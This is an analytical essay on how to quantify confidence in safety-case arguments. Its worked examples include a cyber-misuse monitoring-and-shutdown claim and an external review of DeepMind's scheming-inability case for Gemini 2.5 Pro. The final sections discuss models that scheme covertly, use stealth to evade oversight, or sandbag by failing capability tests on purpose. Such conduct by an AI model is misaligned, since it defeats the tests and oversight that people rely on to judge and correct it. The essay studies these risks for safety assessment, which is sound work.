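The doubt in the parent claim ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150. The inputs mean something slightly different in the rows that use averages, where they are confidence within each part. Most of the spread depends on whether the parent needs every subclaim or only one. If it needs them all, its probability is between 0.55 and 0.8, however the subclaims depend on one another. If any one is enough, its probability is at least 0.9. An assessor should settle that question before refining any estimate to two decimal places.

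Many real steps fall between these cases. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, use rules that separate confidence in a piece of evidence (x) from how strongly it supports the claim (v). For evidence that supports a claim independently, their *noisy-OR* rule gives

1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × (1 − x₂v₂) × …,

where k is the confidence in the claim without any of the evidence. In their example, an algorithm's test results are 90% reliable but support the claim of correctness with a strength of only 17%. An unchecked formal proof is 50% likely to be right and would be decisive if it is. With k at 0, the two together give about 58%, and checking the proof would clearly help more than further tests. If every v is 1 and k is 0, the rule becomes the diversity rule. A matching *noisy-AND* rule becomes the product rule in the same way.

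None of these rules covers dependence between distant branches of an argument. After one safety case was issued, engineers found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every test that used it. The argument tree showed no link between those tests. To find such links in advance, Hobbs and colleagues labelled each piece of evidence in a railway safety case with its author, approver, equipment and dates. One approver, who had signed off almost all the verification reports, had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. Doubting her approvals lowered confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. In a case for an AI model, evidence in different branches could similarly depend on the same elicitation method.

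### A cyber-misuse argument with seven components

Barrett and colleagues applied the sum of doubts and the product, the only rules Assurance 2.0 offered at the time, to part of the inability argument for cyber misuse. Their example concerns novel attacks. Nobody can test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, so this part relies on monitoring after release. It claims that the developer would detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three subclaims support this:

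- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

One sideclaim is that the three stages follow one another without delay. Each subclaim also has its own piece of evidence and its own sideclaim, for example that a test of the shutdown procedure was realistic. The assessor must therefore supply seven numbers, three for evidence and four for sideclaims.

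Barrett and colleagues invented the numbers for illustration. Multiplying the probabilities for each subclaim's evidence and sideclaim gives 48% for detection, 81% for the update and 56% for the shutdown. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example from these three figures. The doubts added up to 1.15, so the sum-of-doubts method gave 0, while the product gave 21.8%. Barrett and colleagues' own product is 17% because it includes 80% confidence in the sideclaim about delays. The zero means that the estimates don't rule out that at least one subclaim always fails, not that the seven-day claim is false.

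Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exact here because each subclaim already assumes that the previous stage has succeeded. It is the exact probability that all three subclaims hold. But the developer might meet the seven-day limit even if one subclaim is false, because a fast update could make up for slow detection, so the probability of the seven-day claim could be higher than 21.8%.

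Barrett and colleagues also asked how probable each input would have to be to give 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. If all seven are equal, each must be about 99.3%, because a total doubt of 5% divided among seven components leaves about 0.7% each. Adding the doubts requires 99.29% and multiplying the probabilities requires 99.27%, since the two rules almost agree at high confidence. They consider such confidence extremely difficult to reach for any claim in this part of the argument, let alone a whole case. If a case had a hundred components that all had to hold, each would need about 99.95%.

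They suggest that separate lines of support for the same claim might help. For example, the developer could look for novel attacks in both dark-web chat groups and intelligence shared by companies' security centres. If each source gave 48% confidence and the two failed independently, the diversity rule would raise confidence in detection to 73%. The product for all three stages would rise only from 22% to 33%, because confidence in the shutdown would still be 56%.

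### Language models as a panel of experts

Someone still has to assign probabilities to the claims at the lowest level of the argument. Some are easy to assign, since a claim that a model scored below a baseline follows directly from the score. Others require a forecast, such as whether executives would take a profitable system offline when the emergency procedure required it. For these, Barrett and colleagues adapted the *Delphi method*, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

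Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. Each copy gave a probability in each round, until the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points or five rounds had passed. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to experts whose answers changed least between rounds. The researchers set the model to give varied answers because a good panel needs a range of views.

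The panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended in October 2023 and since resolved. On these questions, its probabilities were less extreme and better calibrated than those of the site's human forecasters. The humans had newer information, because their forecasts came from just before each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's data ended. The panel tended to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

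This is some evidence that the method works for ordinary forecasting questions, but much weaker evidence that it works for safety cases. Someone who gives the same average probability to every question can be well calibrated, so good calibration does not show that a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Fifty copies of one model also share the same training and probably the same mistakes, so they are not equivalent to 50 independent experts. Barrett and colleagues think a mixed panel of people and models would do better.

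They then used the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight objections to the cyber case was right. Seven estimates were between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, for the objection that a model might scheme to get around the tests, was 19%. Repeating the process ten times changed the answers by only a few percentage points, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that it is accurate. If the estimates were right, the chance that none of the objections holds would be at most 27%, because one objection has a 73% chance of being right. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the case to remove or reduce most of the objections.

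### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016), of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined twelve methods for calculating confidence. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something similar, five used Bayesian networks, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of these methods would give safety engineers trustworthy results. The methods' inventors had rarely run controlled experiments or studied past cases, and had usually offered a single worked example with a plausible answer.

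Graydon and Holloway took many of these examples and changed the inputs until the answers became implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the main results:

- *A weak subclaim among many.* A claim has twenty subclaims, nineteen with high confidence and one with very low confidence. Most methods still give high confidence in the parent. If nineteen are at 95% and one is at 5%, for example, the average is 90.5%.
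- *Splitting a subclaim.* Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author replaces the stronger one with ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new.
- *A worthless hazard list.* An argument that a system is safe because the developer has eliminated every listed hazard depends on the list being complete. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list from 99.9% to 0.01%, one method's confidence in safety fell only from 89.996% to 86.404%.
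- *Outweighed counter-evidence.* In methods that record disbelief as well as belief, many favourable subclaims can hide one that counts against the parent.

They also criticised a formula of Cyra and Górski's that works roughly like the product rule, because one slightly weaker subclaim sharply lowers the result. This criticism is less convincing, because if the parent claim needs every subclaim, confidence in it should fall when one of them weakens.

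### Soundness first, numbers second

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of these failures come from applying arithmetic to arguments that were never sound. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first investigate every objection, then judge whether each claim follows from true subclaims. They calculate confidence only for arguments that pass both checks, so the number measures the strength of an argument already judged sound.

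This order fully removes the problem of counter-evidence being outweighed, because any evidence against a claim counts as an objection, which the developer must deal with before anyone calculates probabilities.

Requiring assessors to accept each subclaim removes a weak one only when the weakness is obvious. Assessors would surely not accept a subclaim at 5%, so the argument would stop there. But suppose they accept nineteen subclaims at 99% and one at 80%. The simple average is 98%, while a parent that needs all twenty cannot be more than 80% likely, and the product is only 66%. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their own new rules are not very sensitive to one weak subclaim among many. They expect a confidence assessment to expose such subclaims, but the average hides them, so a reader has to look at the figure for each subclaim.

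Checking soundness does not solve the splitting problem either. If the weaker subclaim is at 80% instead of 50%, assessors might accept both, and splitting the stronger one into ten pieces would raise the average from 87.5% to 93.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the counterexample contrived, because a problem normally divides into natural parts. They add that a tenth of a test campaign should inspire less confidence than the whole. A simpler answer is to weight each part by its share of the concern. If the stronger subclaim had half the weight, each of its ten pieces should get a twentieth, and the average in the original example stays at 72.5%. The counterexample is therefore a problem only for equal weights, though someone still has to estimate the shares.

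For the hazard list, multiplying the probabilities solves the problem without the soundness check. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the list's completeness as a sideclaim and multiply confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in that sideclaim. With 90% confidence in the rest of the argument, they get 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, 89.9% when it is 99.9%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%. They consider these values appropriate, though they would reject the last version as unsound anyway. The 0.009% makes sense only as a measure of how much support the argument provides. It would be absurd as the probability that the system is safe, because a bad hazard list does not show that a system is dangerous.

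Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, mention a formula that avoids this. As confidence in the sideclaim falls, it moves confidence towards 0.5, which stands for complete ignorance. Here it would give almost exactly 50%. They advise against using it because a number suggests more precision than the knowledge supports.

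### When the evidence is weak throughout

Judging soundness before using probability is harder when nearly every piece of evidence is doubtful. To declare an argument sound, assessors must decide that the evidence for each lowest-level claim is strong enough to treat the claim as true. They base that decision partly on measures such as the likelihood ratio, so they use probability before the soundness verdict as well as after it. Barrett and colleagues point out that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for "strong enough".

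A strict threshold excludes weak arguments before assessors calculate any probabilities. It would have excluded the seven-day claim, because nobody would accept a subclaim held with 48% confidence. The developer would also have had to answer the open objections that earlier attacks went undetected for weeks and that managers under pressure had not followed the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues call confidence figures for claims above an unresolved defeater "meaningless", and calculated theirs only to learn from the exercise. Assessors who follow the rule would record the seven-day claim as "unsupported".

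With a lenient threshold, the logical and numerical assessments can contradict each other. Suppose assessors treat any claim above 85% as true, and an argument requires seven independent components to hold, each with 90% confidence. Every step passes, so the argument counts as sound, yet the probability that all seven hold is 48%. Bloomfield and Rushby allow for this to some extent. They expect the numerical assessment to reveal problems that send assessors back to the logic, so a low probability can lead them to reconsider an argument they had approved in the first stage.

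This matters for inability arguments, because a single doubt about elicitation can weaken most of the evidence. If assessors apply the order strictly, they may never assign a probability to the claim that most needs one. The lack of a probability is a reasonable basis for withholding approval, but it leaves a developer unable to tell which of two unfinished cases is closer to passing.

Hafver and colleagues accept this outcome and use no numbers. Assessors mark a lowest-level claim true or false only if their knowledge is strong, which requires consistent and unambiguous evidence, a trusted source and a sound method. They may also assume a claim is true if someone can enforce it or would notice if it stopped being true. They mark the rest uncertain. If the justification for a step is uncertain or false, the parent claim is uncertain, whatever the status of its subclaims.

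Hafver and colleagues use the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in images and is claimed to do as well as an expert inspecting the structure in person. The tool matched experts who looked at the same images, but experts might find more cracks in person. That doubt alone makes the top claim uncertain. They argue that the assessor should go back and improve the argument if any uncertainty remains. They had not yet tested the method on real cases. In an AI case with weak evidence throughout, it would probably return "uncertain" every time, which would be accurate but would not show progress.

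A developer can still use numbers privately while the argument is unfinished, as long as nobody quotes them as confidence in the finished claim. For the seven-day claim, Barrett and colleagues assumed that disproving the objection about undetected attacks would raise the probability for the detection evidence from 60% to 85%. The product for the whole claim would then rise only from 17% to 25%, which would still be far from acceptable.

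## What each kind of record keeps and loses

The table compares the two methods on the claim that model M cannot do the dangerous task unaided. The statuses come from the grounded procedure and the probabilities from an assessor who started at 0.5, as worked out in earlier sections.

| After entry | Status of the claim | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. M fails every test | justified | 0.909 |
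| 2. Critic doubts the elicitation | defeated | 0.685 |
| 3. Audit finds it mostly sound | justified | 0.840 |
| 4. Outsider reports a success | contested | 0.345 |
| 5. M had help | justified | 0.840 |

The two columns rank the stages differently. The claim was "defeated" after entry 2 and only "contested" after entry 4, yet it was twice as probable after entry 2. "Defeated" means only that no argument for the claim has survived, and the claim can still be probable if the assessor thought it fairly probable to begin with. Readers will go wrong if they take "defeated" to mean "probably false", or if they see 0.685 and don't ask whether anyone has answered the critic.

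Rows 3 and 5 are identical in both columns, although an outsider reported between them that M had succeeded. Only the entries record that report. A status without its reasons loses nearly as much information as a probability does, so the useful comparison is between the full written record and the single number.

### One number, two remedies

The 0.685 after entry 2 came from a 40% chance that the elicitation was poor, which meant that a model with the ability would fail every test 46% of the time. Suppose instead that nobody doubts the elicitation, but the tests are so hard that a capable model fails them all 46% of the time through bad luck. The likelihood ratio and the probability are still 1/0.46 and 0.685.

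If bad luck is the problem, a better test or more testing will help. If the outcomes of separate series are independent, a second failed series raises the probability to 0.825. If poor elicitation is the problem, repeating the same tests adds very little, and the developer needs to improve the elicitation or have someone audit it.

An assessor who publishes the whole calculation lets readers see which quantity is in doubt. For example, BARD, a system that Korb, Nyberg and colleagues built for intelligence analysts (*Individuals vs. BARD*, 2020), has small groups draw a Bayesian network together and settle its probabilities by the Delphi method. Readers can find the doubtful quantity in the network, but not if they receive only the final figure.

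### The case for written reasons

The written record for M after entry 2 contains an unanswered objection about elicitation, so the developer knows what to check next. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and require every step of an argument to include a written justification for why the parent claim follows. A reviewer who disagrees can then point to the sentence they think is wrong.

Written reasons also make it easier to withdraw one item. Suppose that after entry 5 the developer discovers that the program scoring the tests never worked, so M's failures are not evidence. The developer strikes out entry 1. The critic's objection and the audit were about those tests, so they no longer matter. The outside report is still defeated because M had help. No argument for the claim is left, so its status is "gap".

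An assessor who kept only the figure 0.840 cannot remove the tests from it, and a list of how much each entry multiplied the odds is not enough either. The five multipliers are 10, 0.217, 2.42, 0.1 and 10. With the tests removed, no evidence remains, so the right answer is the starting value of 0.5. Dividing the final odds by the first multiplier instead leaves 0.526, or a probability of 0.345, which wrongly suggests that the remaining evidence counts against the claim. The division fails because the second and third multipliers were corrections to the first and meant nothing without it. The assessor needs to have kept the original likelihoods to get the right answer.

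People who revise their beliefs without calculating may do worse. One form of confirmation bias listed in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) is a tendency to change one's mind too little after learning that supporting evidence was bad.

Written reasons also make double-counted evidence easier to find. An assessor who doesn't notice that one report has reached them by three routes will give the same probability as if they had received three independent reports. A reader of the written reasons can spot the repetition, but only if the format has a place for each entry's source and someone fills it in.

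### How much evidence there is, and which way it points

John Maynard Keynes raised another objection to single numbers in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), which is that a probability shows the balance of the evidence but not how much there is. New evidence can make a claim more or less probable, but either way the assessor has more evidence than before. Keynes called the amount of evidence the *weight* of the argument. (Good's "weight of evidence" instead measures how far the evidence favours one side.)

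Suppose two teams test how often M succeeds when someone supplies the missing step. One sees one success in two tries, and the other sees 500 in 1,000. Both reasonably estimate a success rate of 50%. A standard estimation rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each team's count. Under this rule, one more success for each team moves the first team's estimate to 60% and the second's to only 50.05%. The first team's estimate could easily be far wrong, and anyone deciding whether to pay for more tests needs to know that.

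Keynes was unsure how much practical importance to give to weight, the amount of evidence behind a probability. Weight matters to a developer choosing between acting now and testing further, because more tests are most useful where there is little evidence so far. Like a single probability, a written record can fail to show weight, because a long list of entries may contain little independent evidence, but a reader can at least examine the entries and judge the amount. Someone who works with probabilities can report a range, or the belief and plausibility of Dempster–Shafer theory, instead of a single figure.

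### The case for a number

Whoever decides about a release has to weigh how likely a harm is against how bad it would be. Let p be the probability that M has the dangerous ability, L the cost of releasing a model that has it, and B the cost of holding back a model that does not. On average, releasing M costs less than holding it back if

p / (1 − p) < B / L.

After entry 5, p is 0.16 and the left side is 0.19. If a wrong release would be four times as bad as a wrong delay, the right side is 0.25 and the developer should release M. If it would be ten times as bad, the right side is 0.1 and the developer should hold M back. The status is "justified" in both cases, so the developer cannot use it to choose between them. The weakness of the probability is that it depends on the assessor's starting value, and an assessor who started at 0.2 would hold M back in both cases.

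Engineers have to decide how much assurance to pay for. The standard for software in commercial aircraft has five levels of rigour, and the standards for industrial control systems and for cars have four each. Bloomfield and Rushby require a logically sound argument at every level, but they would accept less evidence for items that pose less risk. They think an estimate of confidence helps engineers cut evidence rationally, because it shows how much confidence they lose with each saving.

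A number can also be combined with later experience. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of airliners, whose critical systems should fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Testing alone cannot establish this. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is only about 50%. Reaching even those odds for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years of testing, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

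If the assessors already have, say, 95% confidence that the system contains no critical faults, a period of failure-free testing justifies expecting about ten times as long without a critical failure. The first few aircraft also need assurance for only their first few months, so 10,000 hours of testing might be enough at first, and experience in service can justify the rest. The 95% has to come from a good argument about how the engineers designed and checked the system. Assessors can't do this calculation if they record the conclusion of that argument only as "justified", without a number.

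### Scoring the assessors

Numerical forecasts also let people check how accurate an assessor is. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.84 scores 0.026 if the event happens and 0.706 if it does not, while someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

Scoring can show that experts forecast poorly. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes research in which experts in 1988 forecast events up to five years ahead, such as whether apartheid would end peacefully or a coup would remove Gorbachev. They often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. In 2011 a report for the American National Academy of Sciences called for intelligence agencies to systematically track the accuracy of their analysts' probability forecasts.

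Scoring also lets researchers test ways to improve forecasts. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that, in a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies, less than an hour of training improved participants' Brier scores by 6 to 11% compared with a control group. Researchers could not have measured an effect that small if the forecasters had answered in words.

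This advantage is weaker for inability claims, because there is never a date when everyone learns that M cannot do the task. Assessors could instead forecast an event that can be checked later, such as whether any outside team will get M to do the task within six months. They could also count how often claims marked "justified" in written records were later overturned, which would give the written method a rough score. Under both measures, an assessor would look better than it should if nobody else tested its models.

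### A hundred good steps

If an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The argument is therefore more likely than not to contain a mistake, but a reviewer who reads the steps one at a time will find nothing to object to, and a written record that marks all 100 claims "justified" will not show the problem.

Philosophers have studied this problem through two paradoxes. One is Henry Kyburg's *lottery paradox*. Suppose you accept any claim that is at least 99% probable, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so you should accept that each one will lose. Together, these claims imply that every ticket will lose, although you know that one will win.

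The *preface paradox*, which David Makinson published in 1965, concerns a careful author who believes every claim in her book. In the preface she admits that the book surely contains some mistakes, as other books of its kind do. Both the admission and her belief in each claim seem reasonable, but her beliefs cannot all be true.

Assessors of safety cases can end up in both positions. If they treat each lowest-level claim as true once its evidence passes a threshold, they use the rule that fails in the lottery. And a team that has accepted every claim in a case may still know that earlier cases, such as the one for the Nimrod aircraft, contained serious errors.

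Pollock answered the two paradoxes differently. In the lottery, the argument that ticket 1 will lose conflicts with another argument, that ticket 1 will win because the other 999 tickets will lose and one ticket must win. The same conflict arises for every ticket, and no argument is better than the others, so they defeat one another. Pollock called this *collective defeat*. You may believe that ticket 1 is very likely to lose, but not that it will lose. The grounded procedure gives much the same result and labels the claim about each ticket "contested".

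The preface paradox has a similar argument against each claim in the book: the other claims are all true and the book contains a mistake, so this claim is false. But if the other claims are all true, the book is unusually accurate, and the usual rate of mistakes is no longer a good guide to whether it contains one. That undercuts the argument, so each claim still stands. In the lottery, supposing that the other 999 tickets lose does not weaken the reason to think that one ticket wins.

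The reply to the lottery explains convincingly what to believe, but it helps little with decisions. Suppose a manufacturer knows that one car in a batch of 1,000 has a faulty brake. The claim that a given car is safe is contested for every car, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether to recall them all. For that decision, it helps to know that each car has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous.

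Pollock's reply to the preface paradox is harder to accept for a safety case. He held that a belief validly deduced from justified beliefs is itself justified. An author could therefore combine her claims and conclude that her book contains no mistakes, and a developer could do the same with a case of several hundred claims. A probability avoids both paradoxes because the assessor never has to accept a claim outright. Each step can be 99% likely and the whole argument 37% likely without contradiction.

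The 37% figure is correct only if the steps are independent. Suppose 100 claims are each 99% likely. If exactly one must be false, as with the claims that each ticket will lose in a 100-ticket lottery with one winner, the chance that all are true is zero. If the claims are either all true or all false, it is 99%. An assessor who doesn't know how the steps are connected can't tell whether the argument is almost certainly right or certainly wrong, and has to consult the written argument.

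### "Fair chance" and the O-rings

Bloomfield and Rushby use two American disasters to show how either kind of record can mislead the people who rely on it. One was the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. An assessment beforehand gave the plan a "fair chance" of success, a phrase that officials interpreted differently. Bloomfield and Rushby say this contributed to the failure. If the officials had been given a percentage, they would at least have seen that they disagreed.

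Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers worried that the O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, would not seal properly in cold weather. Managers relied instead on numerical risk estimates that were more precise than the evidence justified and left out much of the uncertainty about how the seals would behave.

Neither story settles which record is better. "Fair chance" was a verdict without reasons, so it had the faults of a bare number and was vague as well. A written list of what could go wrong in Cuba might have helped as much as a percentage. With *Challenger*, the reasons existed, but decision-makers gave the numbers more weight. Assurance 2.0 has a rule that nobody may calculate a probability until every objection has an answer, and such a rule would have made the O-rings a reason to stop. Both stories are also single cases, chosen because they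 ended badly, and they leave out the decisions in which a vague phrase or a shaky estimate did no harm.

### Do structured reasons improve judgement?

Controlled experiments give better evidence than anecdotes, although none of them tests defeaters in a safety case. Most concern the *analysis of competing hypotheses*, a method that Richards Heuer of the CIA devised for intelligence analysts. The analyst draws a matrix with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks how consistent each piece is with each explanation. The analyst judges the explanation with the least evidence against it most likely, without counting evidence in favour. An explanation with four strong points for it and one against can therefore rank below one with almost no evidence either way. The method resembles eliminative argumentation, which also builds confidence by ruling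 things out.

Dhami and colleagues randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average, to two groups of 25. One group received half a day of training in the method and had to use it, while the other could use any approach. Both groups had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Bayes' rule gives the correct tribe a probability of 46%, assuming the characteristics are independent.

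Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the correct tribe, compared with eight of the 24 others who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in each group. Only three trained analysts took the sizes of the tribes into account, compared with 13 in the other group, probably because the matrix has no place for them. Nine trained analysts reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. But 15 trained analysts checked whether their conclusion would change if their assumptions did, compared with only one untrained analyst.

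Mandel, Dhami and Christopher Karvetski had already analysed the probabilities from this experiment in 2018. The four probabilities should have added up to 1, but on average they added up to 1.54 in the untrained group and 1.77 in the trained group. The average error was 0.21 for the untrained group and 0.26 for the trained one, while random answers would have given 0.33. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the method does harm, but it gives no sign that the method improves accuracy.

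The trained analysts were much better at telling which characteristics were informative, but their conclusions were no more accurate. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the others. They seem to have learned to judge each piece of evidence but then failed to combine the pieces.

When the researchers adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 1, the average error across both groups fell from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09. Part of that second reduction comes from averaging itself, which reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount. But averaging also improved the ranking of the tribes, which it did not do for random answers.

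The task strongly favoured numbers. The analysts received exact percentages and a complete list of explanations, and the instructions said that the captive had taken a truth serum, so all the information was accurate. Nobody could raise an objection like the critic's about M, so the experiment left out the situations in which written reasons should help most.

A later experiment used less certain evidence (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020, *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*). In it, 227 Canadian graduates judged six invented cases about gang membership, with evidence that came from informants of varying reliability and included vague terms such as "likely". The group using Heuer's method was no more consistent than the control group, and its members tended to treat evidence that favoured neither side as support for whichever explanation it mentioned. The cases had no correct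 answers, so the experiment measured only whether each person's judgements were consistent with one another. The participants were also not analysts.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an experiment in which people using the matrix tended to rate two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as though they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. Each piece has its own row, and the layout doesn't connect the rows. This weakens the argument that writing evidence down exposes double counting. The format has to require writers to state where each item came from and what it depends on.

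Maegherman, Ask and colleagues (2020), in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let them ask six of 24 questions, 12 about incriminating information and 12 about exonerating information. Both the students who had learned the method and those who had learned only about bias in general preferred exonerating questions, so there was no preference for incriminating information for the method to correct. The students also seemed not to apply the method properly. The British analysts had the same trouble. Only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each explanation, and most of the rest sensibly counted the evidence on both sides.

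The most encouraging result for written reasons comes from a small study that Dhami and colleagues describe. Researchers added premises and critical questions to Heuer's method, much as LARA requires an author to answer set questions about each step. Twenty students learned either the original or the extended method. Those who learned the extended method searched more completely for relevant considerations, stated their assumptions more explicitly and reasoned in a way that others could repeat more easily. Reviewers want these qualities in a safety case, but Dhami and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the additions would make conclusions more accurate.

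## Both methods applied to frontier AI models

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities it would need for harmful *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They published the argument as a safety case, with a diagram and a list of objections. Six outsiders then reviewed the case using Assurance 2.0. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (April 2026) reported the results in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Stephen Barrett had led the earlier work that put probabilities on the cyber-misuse argument, but this time he and the other reviewers used almost no numbers.

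### The argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The main claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had goals that its developers did not intend. Two subclaims support it:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both *stealth* at the level of the most skilled people and at least basic *situational awareness*.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

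Stealth is the ability to act covertly and avoid oversight. Situational awareness means knowing how people train, deploy and oversee language models, using that knowledge to reach a goal, and seeking more of it.

DeepMind's researchers cited other experts to show that severe harm requires situational awareness. They compared the model with an employee to argue that such harm also requires stealth. In their view, ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

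The researchers concluded from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on both stealth and situational awareness. Five stealth tests compared the model with people, for example on whether it could hide the traces of its own actions. Eleven situational awareness tests mostly checked whether it would notice and remove an obstacle in its computer environment.

If severe harm requires both abilities, showing that the model lacks either one is enough. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the model lacks stealth and 80% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two judgements are independent, the diversity rule gives 96% confidence that the model lacks at least one. The reviewers thought that one ability might be enough to cause severe harm, so they recommended arguing that the model lacks both. The product rule would then apply, and the same evidence would give only 64% confidence. The assessor's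 confidence therefore depends on whether severe harm requires both abilities, which the tests did not examine.

The 96% is also too high if both sets of tests could mislead in the same way. For example, if Gemini 2.5 Pro had deliberately done badly on the tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*, its failures in both sets would be poor evidence.

### How the review worked

The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the main claim before they started, and could comment on a draft of the reviewers' paper. Otherwise the reviewers worked from published documents.

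The team members first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Two of them then checked every element of the argument, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. The team also modelled the system, searched the literature, and worked out several ways a model used inside the company could cause severe harm. Finally, they wrote three *counter-cases*, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

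It is hard to say how much the structured method added. Many of the concerns in the final report already appeared in the team's pooled notes from the first reading. Reviewers with more experience of AI, testing and safety engineering found more of them. A few significant points from the first reading never received a full analysis, including that the case covers whether the model could scheme but not whether it would tend to, and that it treats the ability as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part. The structured stage did make the team trace each doubt to a particular claim, which makes the doubts easier for DeepMind to answer.

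### The objections by type

The reviewers listed 20 defeaters when they checked the argument's logic, ten of which DeepMind's researchers had already raised. The list doesn't classify them by type, but most fit Pollock's scheme fairly easily, as these examples show.

| Objection | Raised first by | Target | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model with stealth alone could cause severe harm if its surroundings supplied the information it lacked | reviewers | the claim that harm requires both abilities | rebutting |
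| A model might act too fast for its overseers, so it would need less stealth | DeepMind | the claim that harm requires top human-level stealth | rebutting |
| The cited experts do not agree on how much situational awareness severe harm requires | reviewers | the evidence of expert consensus | undermining |
| The researchers compared the model with very few people, and the results were noisy | DeepMind | the evidence from the stealth tests | undermining |
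| The stealth tests may be too hard or too specific | DeepMind | the step from failing the tests to lacking the ability | undercutting |
| The model may have recognised that it was being tested, or done badly on purpose | DeepMind | the same step | undercutting |

The rebuttals all target subclaims. None shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, and the reviewers say they were not trying to show this. If the rebuttals stand, the main claim loses its support and would be "defeated" under the grounded procedure and "unsupported" under Assurance 2.0.

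The most concrete rebuttals concern the comparison with employees, which relies on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Two errors that involved no stealth are counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated two billion dollars or more in losses in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over 460 million dollars.

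CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the claim as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because the reviewers defined severe harm as losses above a billion dollars, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, and Knight lost less than that. Both incidents were accidents, so they show that a single bad change can get past ordinary controls, but not that a saboteur could rely on this happening. Even so, DeepMind has to support its claim, and the reviewers found an analogy in its paper instead of the "threat modelling and examples" mentioned in the diagram.

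The objection about deliberate underperformance will become more serious as models improve. A model needs situational awareness to recognise a test and choose to fail it. As models get better at this, a capable model becomes more likely to fail, so the likelihood ratio of a failed test falls towards 1. The reviewers similarly say that these tests have a limited shelf life, and that DeepMind gave no way of knowing when it had run out.

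DeepMind's researchers recorded ten of the objections themselves and still concluded that the case would hold for the near future. The reviewers assume that the researchers accepted these objections as residual doubts. But the researchers didn't estimate the risk that each one left or explain why they accepted it, so a reader can't tell whether they judged an objection minor or left it unanswered.

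### Weighing the tests in words

The reviewers judged how strongly each set of results favoured the claim, as a likelihood ratio does, but reported their answers on a five-step verbal scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation:

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | moderate |
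| The model lacks top human-level stealth | weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | weak |

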